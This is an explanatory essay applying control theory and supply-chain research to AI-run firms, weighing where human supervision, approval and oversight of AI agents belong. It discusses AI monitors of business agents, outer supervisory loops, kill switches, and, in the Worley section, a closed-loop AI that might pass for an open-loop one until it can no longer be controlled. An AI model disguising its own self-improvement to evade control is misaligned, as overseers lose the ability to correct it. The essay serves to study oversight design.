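# Feedback Control, System Complexity and the Case for Human Supervision of Machine-Run Firms

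## Firms as feedback loops and what the question asks

A feedback loop measures a system's output and uses the measurement to adjust the system. Control theory, a branch of applied mathematics and engineering, studies when such loops settle, when they swing out of control, and how well the best of them can perform. Engineers developed it for machines, but economists and management writers have applied it to companies and whole economies since the middle of the twentieth century. Now that AI models can set prices, order goods and write to suppliers, it can also be applied to machine-run firms, meaning businesses whose software makes the operating decisions without routine human approval. Some writers argue from control theory and the study of complex systems that such firms will still need people to supervise them. Whether they are right depends on what feedback can do and on what "supervise"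 means.

### The parts of a loop

A room thermostat has all the parts of a feedback loop. Its thermometer is the sensor. Its controller, the part that turns measurements into actions, compares the reading with a target of, say, 20°C and switches the boiler on or off. An open window is a disturbance, an outside change that pushes the room away from its target. The radiators take some minutes to warm up, so there is a delay between the disturbance and the correction taking effect.

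For example, a shop wants 100 tins of coffee in stock at closing time every Sunday and sells 20 in an ordinary week. On Sunday night, software works out the stock from the till records, which serve as the sensor, and orders the usual 20 tins plus half of any shortfall. The gain, which is the size of the correction relative to the error, is therefore one half. The order arrives on Monday morning. One Wednesday, a coach party buys 40 extra tins. Sunday's stock is 60, so the error is 40 and the software orders 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 tins. They arrive on Monday, a delay of five days from the coach party's purchase. On the next three Sundays the stock is 80, 90 and 95. The error halves each week, and a loop whose errors shrink in this way after a disturbance is stable.

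The rule works less well if ordinary sales rise permanently to 30 tins a week. Stock then settles at 80, because the software orders the 10 extra tins only while there is a shortfall of 20. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* (2009) describes the same flaw in a simple cruise control, which never quite reaches the speed the driver chose. Engineers fix this with integral feedback, which adds up the error over time, so that even a small gap leads to a larger correction if it persists. A shopkeeper can also fix the stock problem by noticing the shortfall and raising the usual order to 30.

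In all these cases the action opposes the error, so the feedback is negative. Positive feedback reinforces a change, whether or not the change is welcome. In one example from American Scientist, high demand raises prices, which then curb demand (negative feedback). In another, rising prices lead workers to seek higher wages, which push prices up again (positive feedback). A shop can also enter a positive loop if it cuts its range after a bad month, loses customers for lack of choice and then cuts the range again. Each cut may seem prudent to the manager who makes it.

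### Loops inside loops

A firm runs many feedback loops at once, at very different speeds. It may change prices by the minute, reorder stock by the week and revise its strategy once a year. The slower loops usually set the targets for the faster ones. For example, the yearly plan fixes what the firm sells and at what margin, and the reordering software works within that plan.

Engineers build machines this way on purpose. In *Using Feedback Control Principles as Guiding Metaphors for Business Processes*, a paper for the 2022 American Control Conference, Abramovitch explains that a fast inner loop can make a component that is difficult to control steady enough for the outer loop to treat it as simple. Similarly, an owner whose reordering works can plan the year without thinking about coffee. This simplification holds only if the inner loop has short delays, stays away from hard limits such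 as the cash in the bank, and is tested before anyone relies on it. Abramovitch also suggests, as a rule of thumb, measuring 10 to 20 times faster than the process one wants to adjust. By that rule, a shop that counts its stock weekly can steer changes that unfold over 10 to 20 weeks but is poorly suited to steering faster ones.

Abramovitch treats these principles as "guidelines, rather than actual rules" when the system is a business. Firms change over time, people inside them pursue their own interests, and managers measure many things rarely or not at all, so nobody can write the equations needed for a proof, as engineers can for an aircraft or an amplifier. The same caution applies to every engineering theorem applied to companies, including those that favour human supervision.

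Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, named the study of control and communication in animals and machines with his book *Cybernetics* in 1948. In 1949 A. W. H. Phillips, an engineer turned economist, demonstrated the MONIAC at the London School of Economics. It was a seven-foot machine in which coloured water stood for money flowing through a national economy. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, worked out how many different responses a regulator needs to hold a system steady. Jay Forrester of MIT simulated factories and their suppliers as feedback loops. Dubberly Design Office's *Systems Theory in Design* (2020) reproduces his view that people and industries do everything "in the context of an information-feedback system". Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, described the whole company as a set of nested regulators in *Brain of the Firm* (1972).

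Economists became less enthusiastic about this approach after 1976, when Robert Lucas of the University of Chicago objected that people change their behaviour once they can predict a policy. Customers who work out a shop's discount rule, for example, will wait for the discount. A thermostat doesn't have this problem, because a room can't predict what it will do. The reply in American Scientist is that controller and system always affect each other in a closed loop, and that the pair still settles if the conditions for stability hold. For a firm, it is hard to tell whether they hold, because someone has to know enough about the customers to check.

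### The argument for human supervision

The case for keeping people in charge draws on control theory, cybernetics and work on AI oversight. At full strength it runs like this:

1. A firm survives by feedback. Customers, suppliers and rivals change in ways that no plan foresees, so something must keep measuring results and correcting course.
2. Every controller acts late, measures only part of what matters and works from an incomplete picture of the business. Some disturbances will be more than it can handle, and some of its corrections will do harm.
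3. A controller cannot learn from its own error signal that its target is wrong or its sensor misleading. If thieves empty the coffee shelf, the till records still show 100 tins and the error is zero.
4. So a firm needs a supervising loop, a slower outer loop that watches the controller and can correct, limit or stop it.
5. A machine supervisor that resembles the machines below it is liable to miss what they miss, and another machine on top only moves the problem up a level.
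6. People fail in different ways from software and can judge situations that nobody prepared for. The firm also exists to serve people's aims, and people answer for the harm it does.
7. Software acts fast and its errors spread, so a supervisor who arrives after the event arrives too late.
8. Therefore a machine-run firm needs people who supervise it while it runs.

The conclusion contains three claims: the firm needs some supervising loop, the supervisor must be a person, and this person must act while the decisions are taking effect. Someone can accept one and reject another, and much of the disagreement about machine-run firms comes from treating them as a single claim.

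Everything up to the fourth step supports only the need for a supervising loop, and engineers already build such loops out of software. Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025), in *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, propose putting an outer "autonomy loop" around every control loop on a spacecraft. An inner loop might turn the solar panels whenever their current drops. The outer loops set the tasks that the inner loops carry out. A spacecraft is far better understood than a company, with engineers' specifications for every part, so the design does not prove that software could supervise a business. It does show that a system can be supervised without being supervised by a person.

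A person can also supervise without acting in real time. A board of directors that meets four times a year supervises a firm but approves almost none of its daily decisions. The case for real-time supervision rests on speed, but if errors spread within seconds, the supervisor has to react within seconds, which people mostly cannot do. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that some systems, such as a car's fuel injection, run too fast for meaningful human monitoring. Engineers set the limits on fuel injection beforehand, and the hardware enforces them. So the faster a firm's errors spread, the more it needs real-time supervision and the weaker the case for giving that job to a person.

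### What a human supervisor does

People can have at least three roles in an automated firm. They can approve each action before it happens, which writers on automation call being "in the loop". They can also be "on the loop", which means watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Immanuel Barshi, who draws this distinction with aviation in mind, adds that the watcher must be ready to take over if the automation fails. In the third role, people set the aims and leave the execution to machines. In the coffee shop, the first role would belong to a manager who signs every Sunday order, the second to a manager who sees the orders on a screen and can cancel them, and the third to an owner who decides that the shop should stock 100 tins, or whether it should sell coffee at all.

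These roles require very different amounts of work. Signing one order a week takes a minute. If the shop also reprices 1,000 products every minute and a careful approval takes ten seconds, the owner needs about 167 people doing nothing else. A firm under that pressure will be tempted to let people sign without thinking, though an organisation chart would still show them as "in the loop". Manheim and Homewood warn of this case, in which a person approves a decision that the computer has in effect already made, and the system's design leaves no room for independent judgement.

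Manheim and Homewood's main contribution is to distinguish control from oversight, both of which they call "supervision". Control is operational and takes place before or during an activity to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and it serves to detect failures, repair them or give people incentives to avoid future ones. The boundary between the two is partly a management choice. A factory line with a human quality inspector can be described as an automated process under outside oversight, or as a larger system with a person inside its control loop. They accept both descriptions if the firm states which it means and how the supervision works.

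Control in advance requires a known system, enough feedback and a definition of what the machine may do. Manheim and Homewood hold that nobody can design limits that reliably contain the machine's failures once the setting changes or its scope is open-ended. Oversight requires someone who understands the system well enough to spot a failure. It can repair damage only if the damage is reversible, as it sometimes is when a bank catches a fraud late and reverses the transfer, but not when a firm has sent out a poisoned shipment. Oversight meant to prevent harm also requires some form of control, so that the supervisor can intervene and not just report.

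Under this distinction, human control also doesn't have to happen in real time. An owner who caps any single order at 200 tins, and has the software enforce the cap, exercises control while asleep.

### Who leans which way

Gordon Worley's essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* uses control theory to argue for keeping people involved, though its subject is existential risk, not business. A closed-loop system receives its own results as input and can revise its plan in response, while an open-loop system carries out its plan without being able to do so. In Worley's example of a machine that makes paperclips, the open-loop version depends on someone else to improve its output, which gives a person the chance to apply judgement, whereas the closed-loop version can improve without anyone. Worley therefore proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, above all on AIs that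 improve themselves or train other AIs, and guesses that it would make the world perhaps 20% safer, though the essay gives no derivation for that number.

Worley raises several objections to the idea. No real system is fully open-loop, and two open-loop systems can combine into a closed one. A language model whose weights never change can still alter its behaviour through its memory. A closed-loop AI might pass for an open-loop one until it is too late to control. People will also keep improving open-loop AIs, which can make them dangerous. A commenter adds that advanced manufacturing plants have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, with upper and lower limits on each adjustment.

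That last point is the most damaging for firms, because a business cannot do without feedback. Under Worley's moratorium, people would have to supply the corrections themselves. A narrower point still holds, which is that a person should have a say when an AI changes how it pursues its goal. This favours a human supervisor, but one who may act only occasionally. Worley's other comparison, between an automatic nuclear "dead hand" and a system in which a person makes the final decision to launch, does support real-time approval, but it concerns a single irreversible act.

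By contrast, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that puts AI agents in charge of real shops and vending machines, aims for "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, it calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". The company still supervises its agents and does research on controlling AI. Its *Safety Report August 2025* describes AI agents that monitor the business agents in real time, with staff reviewing some of the work. Skyfall AI has a similar ambition. Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, reported that it wanted to buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million and have its AI take over more and more of the decisions.

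Others would keep people involved, but at a distance. Masad (2026), in *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company*, describes a vision for the software company Replit in which people set direction and AI agents do the work. Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, wants rules that do not assume a human in the loop, but would give regulators, who are outside the firm, a "kill switch" for an autonomous organisation whose transactions threaten financial markets. In Benedict's opening scenario, AI agents trade in milliseconds and the authorities step in after confidence has been damaged. A switch that waits for an official would therefore help only against harm that builds more slowly.

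## Delay and over-correction

The coffee shop's stock settles under the reordering rule because every order arrives the next morning, before the software counts the stock again. Suppose the supplier moves away and each delivery takes two weeks longer, so Sunday night's order arrives fifteen days later, on a Monday. The software still orders the usual 20 tins plus a share of any shortfall, and it doesn't count tins already on their way. One busy afternoon can now make the stock swing indefinitely.

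American Scientist uses a shower to explain how delay leads to over-correction. The water is too cool, so the bather turns the tap. Nothing happens for a few seconds, so the bather turns it further, and the water comes out too hot. Turning the tap back produces the same mistake in the other direction, and the swings can grow until the shower alternates between its hottest and coldest. Governments have a similar difficulty, because economic statistics describe the past few months and policy changes take months to have their full effect.

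### How a sensible rule becomes unstable

Let e(t) be the shortfall on Sunday t, β the gain, and δ the extra delay in weeks. With next-day delivery δ is 0, and with the distant supplier it is 2. Then

e(t+1) = e(t) − βe(t−δ)

In words, next Sunday's shortfall is this Sunday's minus a correction that the software worked out δ weeks ago. The errors die away only if

0 < β < 2 sin(π/(4δ+2))

At the ceiling, a swing neither grows nor shrinks. Substituting e(t) = zᵗ into the first equation gives β = z^δ(1 − z). For a steady swing, z is a complex number of size one that turns through some angle θ each week, so the right-hand side has size 2 sin(θ/2). Since β is a positive real number, the right-hand side must be too, and the smallest angle that satisfies this is θ = π/(2δ+1). Putting this angle into 2 sin(θ/2) gives the ceiling. At this angle, each full swing takes 4δ+2 weeks.

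| Extra delay δ (weeks) | Ceiling on the gain β | Length of the swing at the ceiling (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 |

For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the ceiling.

With the distant supplier, the shop is safe at a gain of 0.5. Suppose a coach party buys 10 extra tins. The shelf holds 90 on Sunday, so the software orders 25. Nothing extra has arrived by the next two Sundays, so the shelf still holds 90 and the software orders 25 each time. It has now ordered 15 extra tins to fill a gap of 10. The stock rises about 7 tins above 100, falls about 6 below it, and then rises 4 above it. Each swing is about three quarters the size of the last.

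A gain of 1, which means ordering exactly what is missing, makes the stock swing widely even though customers have bought exactly 20 tins every week since the coach party left. The software orders 10 extra tins on each of three Sundays. From the first Sunday on, the stock runs 90, 90, 90, 100, 110, 120, 120, 110, 90, 70, 60, 70, 100, 140. At 140 the formula gives an order of minus 20 tins. The shop can't send tins back, so it orders none, and from then on the stock repeats an eleven-week cycle between 60 and 170 tins.

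There is a simple cure. If the software subtracts the extra tins already on order from the shortfall, it orders 10 extra on the first Sunday and none on the next two, and the stock is back at 100 on the fourth. The gain is still 1. So the ceiling applies to a rule that looks only at the shelf, and a rule with a better memory can escape it, provided the supplier delivers what it promised. (The recurrence also describes errors that stay put when nobody corrects them. Errors that grow by themselves leave less room for delay.)

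### Swings that grow along a supply chain

Even a stable rule can make trouble for the firm's suppliers. In a chain of firms that order from one another, orders usually vary more at each step away from the customer, which supply-chain researchers call the bullwhip effect. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how large it must be when a shop forecasts demand from recent sales. If the shop averages the last p weeks and needs enough stock to cover a delivery time of L weeks, the variance of its orders is at least

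1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

times the variance of customer demand, assuming that one week's demand says nothing about the next. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

With L = 4 and p = 10, one week of sales 10 tins above normal raises the forecast by 1 tin a week. The shop wants four weeks' cover, so it raises its target by 4 tins and orders 14 extra: 10 to replace what it sold and 4 to reach the new target. Ten weeks later the busy week drops out of the average and the shop orders 4 fewer. Each unit of unexpected demand therefore adds 1.4 units to one order and subtracts 0.4 from a later one, and 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12. *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure* (Michna, 2014) later derived the formula as an equality for demand that depends each week on the week before.

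If four firms in a row do this, and each sees only the orders from the firm below, the variance of orders grows to 2.12⁴, or about 20 times that of customer demand. If all four can see what customers buy, the formula applies once to the combined delivery time of 16 weeks, and the variance grows to 9.3 times that of demand. Chen and colleagues show that sharing information reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Averaging over 40 weeks instead of 10 would help more, reducing the growth across four firms to about 2.2 times, but a lasting change in demand would then take most of a year to show up fully in the forecast.

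### People and AI agents in the beer game

The beer game, which MIT developed to teach management students about these effects, puts people in such a chain. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how much to order from the next stage up. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case in an unfilled order costs $1. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, analysed eleven games with 44 students and executives. Customers bought four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week on. Yet factory orders peaked at 32 cases on average, and orders and stocks rose and fell in waves about 21 weeks long. The teams' costs were on average ten times those of a simple ordering rule that had well-chosen settings and used only information the players had.

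Sterman then fitted a decision rule to each player's behaviour. On average, the players took account of only 34% of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. He compares this to a hungry restaurant customer who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although demand had changed only once. When he replaced the players with the fitted rules, costs fell by about 5%, because the rules were more consistent than the players.

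Telling people more about demand doesn't eliminate the bullwhip effect. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, gave every player the true distribution of customer demand and removed the usual business reasons for uneven orders, but the effect remained. Practice does seem to help. Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly over repeated games, so a single session probably understates how well people can learn to play.

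In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek and GPT models play all four roles in the same game and told them the distribution of demand. The variance of orders still rose along the chain, by 74% to 82% depending on the models. The average variance was between 29 and 58 for the AI teams, against more than 1,000 in two studies of people. But the medians were much closer, at 12 to 23 for the AI teams and 20 to 31 for people. A typical AI team was only somewhat steadier than a typical human one, and most of the gap in the averages came from a few people whose orders varied wildly.

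Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, compared AI agents with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Without any special preparation, agents running the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% below the students', and those running GPT-5 mini had costs 33% below. The best set-up had costs 80% below. However, GPT-5 mini's costs varied widely over 30 runs with identical demand, averaging 3,927 but reaching 8,644 in the worst run. Even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, the agents' orders differed from run to run, and the differences grew over time and further up the supply chain.

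Taking a majority vote over as many as 100 answers did not fix this, which suggests that the agents lacked a sound ordering policy and were not just making random errors. A spending cap reduced GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%. Training Qwen-3 4B on simulated supply chains had a larger effect, cutting its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of its worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. When Long and colleagues trained each agent separately on only its own costs, the extreme orders remained.

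Newer models do better in ordinary conditions. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested four of them in a version of the game with daily orders and a port that a typhoon might close. In normal weather, all four models' orders varied less than customer demand at every stage of the chain. On the same chain, a rule based on Sterman's players produced factory orders 3.76 times as variable as demand.

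The researchers then added a warning that the port had a 50% chance of closing, and updated the warning four days later. The table compares the models with simple rules that restock to a fixed target.

| Model | Extra cost in normal weather, compared with the simple rule | Share of goods on order that the agents counted | Extra orders after a warning that worsened, as a multiple of a buffer equal to the expected shortage | Cost added by the warnings |
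|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 69–90% | 0.89 | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 47–80% | 1.84 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 52–84% | 3.34 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 27% at most | 2.36 | 169 |

For comparison, the simple rule's total cost in normal weather was 593. The added cost was statistically clear only for the two Claude models, which did worse with the warnings than without them in all ten demand scenarios. Sonnet, which lost the most, counted an even smaller share of the goods on order than Sterman's players did. Sonnet's importer ordered more each day while the port was shut, although none of those goods could arrive until it reopened. Joo and colleagues ran every model at low reasoning effort with one wording of the instructions, so other settings might change the ranking. The ranking also calls for caution because results in *MANGO Arena* (2026), another supply-chain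 test for AI agents, varied enough between runs to reverse conclusions about which model was better.

The typical mistake in handling delay is forgetting what is already on its way. Untrained people make this mistake badly and some AI models hardly make it at all, so these experiments don't support the idea that people are especially good at handling delay. The experiments do support testing an agent on false alarms and rare events before a firm relies on it, because the models' smooth orders in ordinary weeks revealed little about how they would react to a warning.

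### Delayed verification among language models

The same mathematics may apply when AI agents check each other's work. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models a group of language-model agents that discuss a claim while a verifier corrects them. Each agent's belief is a number, and its error is that number's distance from the truth. In every round, the agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs, and the verifier pushes them towards the truth based on what they believed δ rounds earlier. Some faulty agents also pull the group away from the truth.

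If the agents influence each other equally in both directions, the network's errors split mathematically into separate patterns, each with its own version of the shop's equation. When messages between agents are as slow as the verifier, the sum of the two gains must stay below 2 sin(π/(4δ+2)). When the agents receive each other's messages immediately and adjust gradually, the limit on the verifier's gain alone is somewhat higher, but for delays of two rounds or more it still falls as the delay grows. In a stable group, a stronger verifier further reduces the faulty agents' influence, but strengthening it past the limit makes the errors swing and grow.

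Itkin tested this in three ways. In a computer simulation without language models, swings began within about 2% of the predicted ceiling, the smallest difference the test could measure. The second test used six language models and eight questions with numerical answers. A program calculated a correction with a gain of 0.5, based either on the current answer or on the one from five rounds earlier, and the agents had instructions to follow it. With a five-round delay, the ceiling is 0.285, so a gain of 0.5 should make the errors swing. Depending on the model, 58% to 100% of runs overshot the truth in both directions with the delay, compared with at most 4% without it. Qwen3.6-35B's answers varied nearly five times as much with the delay as without it.

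The third test was closer to real fact-checking. It used 400 new factual questions, three agents that could change their answers, four that always gave wrong answers, and a language model as the verifier, again with a delay of either zero or five rounds. The result was inconclusive because the agents often declined to answer, and the delay could have made their errors more or less variable depending on how one treats those missing answers. On one of the two question sets, the agents declined slightly less often with the delay, but this does not show that their answers were steadier.

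The September 2026 revision reports that an indexing mistake had made every delay labelled as nonzero in the earlier experiments one round shorter than its label. It also withdraws a claim about which combinations of gain and delay are stable, and the interpretation of a test meant to detect instability. In the numerical experiment, five of the six models showed a clear effect of delay when Itkin counted all runs. The original plan counted only runs in which the answers moved enough. Under that plan, two models had no usable comparison and only three of the other four showed a clear effect. The main limitation is that the agents in that experiment followed a correction that a program had calculated for them. The experiment shows that language models can pass along a delayed correction, including its swings, but whether ordinary verification behaves like the equation remains unknown.

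### Where human approval belongs

Approval takes time, which adds delay to a feedback loop. In the shop with the distant supplier, a gain of 0.5 was safe. If the owner now wants a manager to sign every order, and the manager is busy and takes a week, the delay δ rises from 2 to 3. The ceiling on the gain then falls from 0.618 to 0.445, which is below the shop's 0.5. After the coach party's visit, the stock is 10 tins short, then 12.5 over, then 15 short, then almost 18 over. The manager has signed every order unchanged, so the wait alone has made the shop unstable.

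The effect depends on the length of the wait relative to the time between decisions. If the manager signs within ten minutes on Sunday night, nothing changes. But if software adjusts prices every minute, and each change takes effect before the next, the same ten minutes make δ equal to 10 and cut the ceiling from 2 to 0.15. Queues of unsigned work would lengthen the wait further. Approval also adds to the bullwhip effect, since the delivery time L runs from the decision to the arrival of the goods. Increasing L from 4 to 6 raises the variance after four firms from about 20 to about 73 times that of customer demand.

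A manager who remembers the unsigned orders can cut the later ones, the same fix that worked for the software, though judging by Sterman's players, many people would forget. The firm can also lower the gain to allow for the delay, but it will then recover more slowly from every disturbance. Sending only unusually large orders to the manager saves time, but it delays the corrections for the biggest errors. None of this applies to a single decision that nobody will revise in response to its results, such as selling the shop's building. There is no loop to destabilise, so waiting a week for a signature only delays the sale by a week.

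Defenders of human supervision can reasonably reply that the person can sit in a slower outer loop, for example by reviewing the stock target each quarter. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend this arrangement for machines such as robots and power grids, with a language model as the slow supervisor. A fast controller with proven stability does the moment-to-moment work, and the language model only adjusts its goals and limits. If the model answers late or not at all, the controller continues with the last instructions it received. A person could fill the same role. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a classroom experiment with one such arrangement, in which an AI agent orders stock every period and a person can advise it every four periods.

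An outer loop still has a delay, but it is measured in quarters rather than weeks. If the owner corrects the target each quarter using figures that are one quarter old, δ is 1 and the ceiling on the share of the gap closed each time is also 1, so closing half the gap is safe. Closing more than the whole gap would start a new swing in the target itself. The arrangement also depends on the inner loop being stable on its own and the supervisor's errors being bounded. Du and Chan offer it as a template for designers rather than a theorem, and they call the lack of formal stability proofs the central open problem in their field.

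The reply therefore supports keeping a human supervisor, but not requiring human approval of every fast decision. Between reviews, only the limits the owner set in advance constrain the software. An owner who reviews the shop every quarter can correct a poor stocking policy, but would be too late to stop a pricing error that empties the shop's bank account in an afternoon.

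## Trade-offs no controller can avoid

The coffee shop cured its swings by counting the tins already on order, but no controller can cure every problem. In 1945 Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a theorem about feedback amplifiers. It implies that feedback that reduces errors at some speeds must increase them at others.

Engineers sort disturbances by frequency, meaning how often they rise and fall in a given time. The sensitivity function, written S, is the factor by which feedback shrinks or enlarges a disturbance at each frequency. Suppose the shop's customers alternate between buying 30 tins one week and 10 the next. If the software always ordered 20 tins, the stock would swing 5 tins either side of its average. With next-day delivery and a gain of one half, it swings 6.7 tins either side, because the software orders extra tins just before each slow week.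 So S is 1.33 for a two-week swing, but only 0.24 for one that takes a year.

The table gives S for four ordering rules, compared with a shop that always orders 20 tins.

| Delivery | Extra tins ordered each Sunday | S for a year-long swing | Largest S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next day | Half the shortfall | 0.24 | 1.3, for 2-week swings |
| 15 days | Half the shortfall | 0.25 | 6.0, for 10- to 11-week swings |
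| 15 days | A quarter of the shortfall | 0.50 | 1.8, for 13-week swings |
| 15 days | The whole shortfall, minus extra tins on order | 0.36 | 2.0, for 2- and 6-week swings |

Moving the supplier farther away barely affects the year-long swing, but it makes swings of ten or eleven weeks six times as large. Halving the gain removes most of that increase but weakens control of the year-long swing. Counting the tins on order is a good compromise, though it still doubles some swings.

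### Bode's integral

Bode's theorem gives the exact balance between shrinking and enlarging:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π·ΣRe(p)

Here ω is frequency, and the sum on the right covers the system's unstable poles, which are the rates p at which uncorrected errors grow. The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where it enlarges them. If there are no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero, so the negative and positive contributions must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989), a control engineer at Honeywell, called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not remove it.

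Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) set out the assumptions in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*. The loop must be linear, so that doubling a disturbance doubles the response, and time-invariant, so that the same disturbance has the same effect next month. It must be stable with the controller running. Its response to fast signals must also fade at least as quickly as the inverse square of the frequency. If it fades more slowly, feedback can do more good than harm overall, and in one of their examples the integral is −π/2 instead of zero. They also derive a version for systems with many inputs and outputs, which are closer to a firm. This version limits a combined measure of all the outputs, so a designer can move errors between outputs as well as between frequencies.

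Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth over a frequency band of width W, and can act only over a further band of width 2W. Since ln 0.1 is about −2.3, the first band contributes −2.3W to the integral. The second must contribute +2.3W, or 1.15 per unit of width. Since e^1.15 is about 3.2, feedback enlarges disturbances in the second band about 3.2 times on average (a geometric average, because the integral adds logarithms).

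A shop that counts its stock weekly can't detect swings shorter than two weeks. If its software cuts every swing longer than six weeks to a tenth of its size, the swings of two to six weeks, which cover a frequency range twice as wide, grow to 3.2 times their size on average.

A controller cannot spread the enlargement over all higher frequencies so thinly that nobody would notice. In the printed version of the lecture, Stein (2003) argues that this would require the loop to respond precisely at frequencies where real equipment is unpredictable. Hardware limits every physical system's "available bandwidth", whatever the design of its controller. More bandwidth does reduce the enlargement. If the shop counted, ordered and received tins every day, it would have ten times as much room to spread the enlargement, and the factor would fall from 3.2 to about 1.12. This favours fast controllers,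 provided the suppliers can keep up.

### Errors that grow by themselves

When errors grow without correction, the right-hand side of Bode's equation is positive, so feedback enlarges disturbances more than it shrinks them. Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings. At some speeds its pitch errors grew at a rate of 6 per second, while its airframe and computers responded reliably only up to about 40 radians per second (the available bandwidth). From these numbers and the performance the designers wanted, Stein calculated that even the best controller would enlarge some disturbances about 1.75 times, which was too much to meet the military's usual safety margins. Several teams using advanced design software had failed to find an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available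 bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate.

A controller also reacts to errors in its measurements. The complementary sensitivity function, T, is the factor by which a measurement error or a change in the target appears in the output. At every frequency S + T = 1, so a controller can't make both close to zero. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that if uncorrected deviations grow at rate p and corrections arrive after a delay τ, the peak of |T| is at least e^(pτ), whatever the controller.

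The proof is short. In any stable loop, T must equal 1 when its input variable s equals p. The delay multiplies T by e^(−pτ) at that point, so the rest of T must equal e^(pτ) there. By the maximum modulus principle, a standard theorem about complex functions, the peak of T over all frequencies is at least e^(pτ).

Suppose a firm has a loss that grows by 10% a day, so p = 0.1 per day. If the firm's corrections take three days, the peak is at least e^0.3, or about 1.35. If they take 14 days, it is at least e^1.4, or about 4.1. (These figures treat the growth as continuous. With 10% added once a day, they are 1.33 and 3.8.) A $1,000 loss grows to about $1,350 in three days, so the correction has to cover about $1,350. If the $1,000 loss was a misreading, the correction is itself a mistake of about $1,350. The theorem gives a lower bound for the worst case, an error that recurs at the frequency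 the corrections amplify most, so a typical misreading may do less damage.

In Leong and Doyle's model, the controller is a human brain. People take about 0.3 seconds to see a stick tilt and respond. For a stick with an effective length of one metre, their formula gives a peak of at least 2.6. For 25 centimetres, the minimum is 6.7, which is why short sticks are so hard to balance. Watching a point lower down the stick hides some of its movements, which multiplies the minimum peak by (p+q)/|p−q|, where q is the rate at which the movement becomes invisible. If q is twice p, the minimum triples. A firm that watches the wrong sales figure could have a similar problem, and interpreting that figure more intelligently wouldn't solve it.

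Growth also creates a point of no return, because no controller has unlimited power. If a loss grows by 10% a day and the firm can recover at most $1,000 a day, the firm can no longer stop the loss once it passes $10,000. Stein's example is the Chernobyl reactor, where at low power more steam strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. On the night of the accident in 1986, the operators twice disabled automatic shutdown circuits and left six to eight control rods in the reactor, although the rules required at least 30. When the power rose, the automatic controller inserted the available rods at full speed, but this was too slow. Stein argues that automatic shutdown would have saved the plant if the operators had left it on or had been unable to turn it off.

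### An optimal controller can be fragile

These limits describe the best possible performance, but aiming for the best has its own risks. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) examined controllers designed to keep errors and corrections as small as possible, on average, in a linear system with noisy measurements. He showed that these controllers have no guaranteed margin of safety, so an optimal design can become unstable even when its model of the system is only slightly wrong.

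Doyle proved this with a small example in which the margin can be as thin as one likes. If the weight on errors and the strength of the noise are both set to 60, the loop goes unstable when the controller's actions turn out more than 1% stronger or 8% weaker than its model assumes. This doesn't mean that all optimal controllers are fragile, and Doyle's advice was to test the margins of each design. A firm should do the same with an AI agent that earns the highest profit in a simulation, since customers will never respond to a discount exactly as the simulated ones did. (Designs can also be robust to the shocks their makers expected and fragile to others.)

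### From amplifiers to firms

A firm is neither linear nor time-invariant. The shop can't order a negative number of tins, and an AI agent that learns will react differently next month. Bode's integral therefore doesn't apply to a firm as it stands. Since the 1990s, researchers have used information theory to find out how much of it still holds for such systems.

*Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* (Martins, Dahleh and Doyle, 2007) proves the broadest of these results. It measures performance by entropy rate, roughly how unpredictable a signal remains to someone who knows its past. If the controller has no advance information about disturbances, the errors have at least as high an entropy rate as the disturbances. Feedback can therefore remove only the predictable part of a disturbance. The result holds even if the system is nonlinear and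 the controller is nonlinear or changes over time, but the controller cannot use future information and the loop must have a delay of at least one step. To derive a trade-off between frequencies like Bode's, Martins and colleagues also assume a linear, time-invariant system and errors whose statistics eventually settle down.

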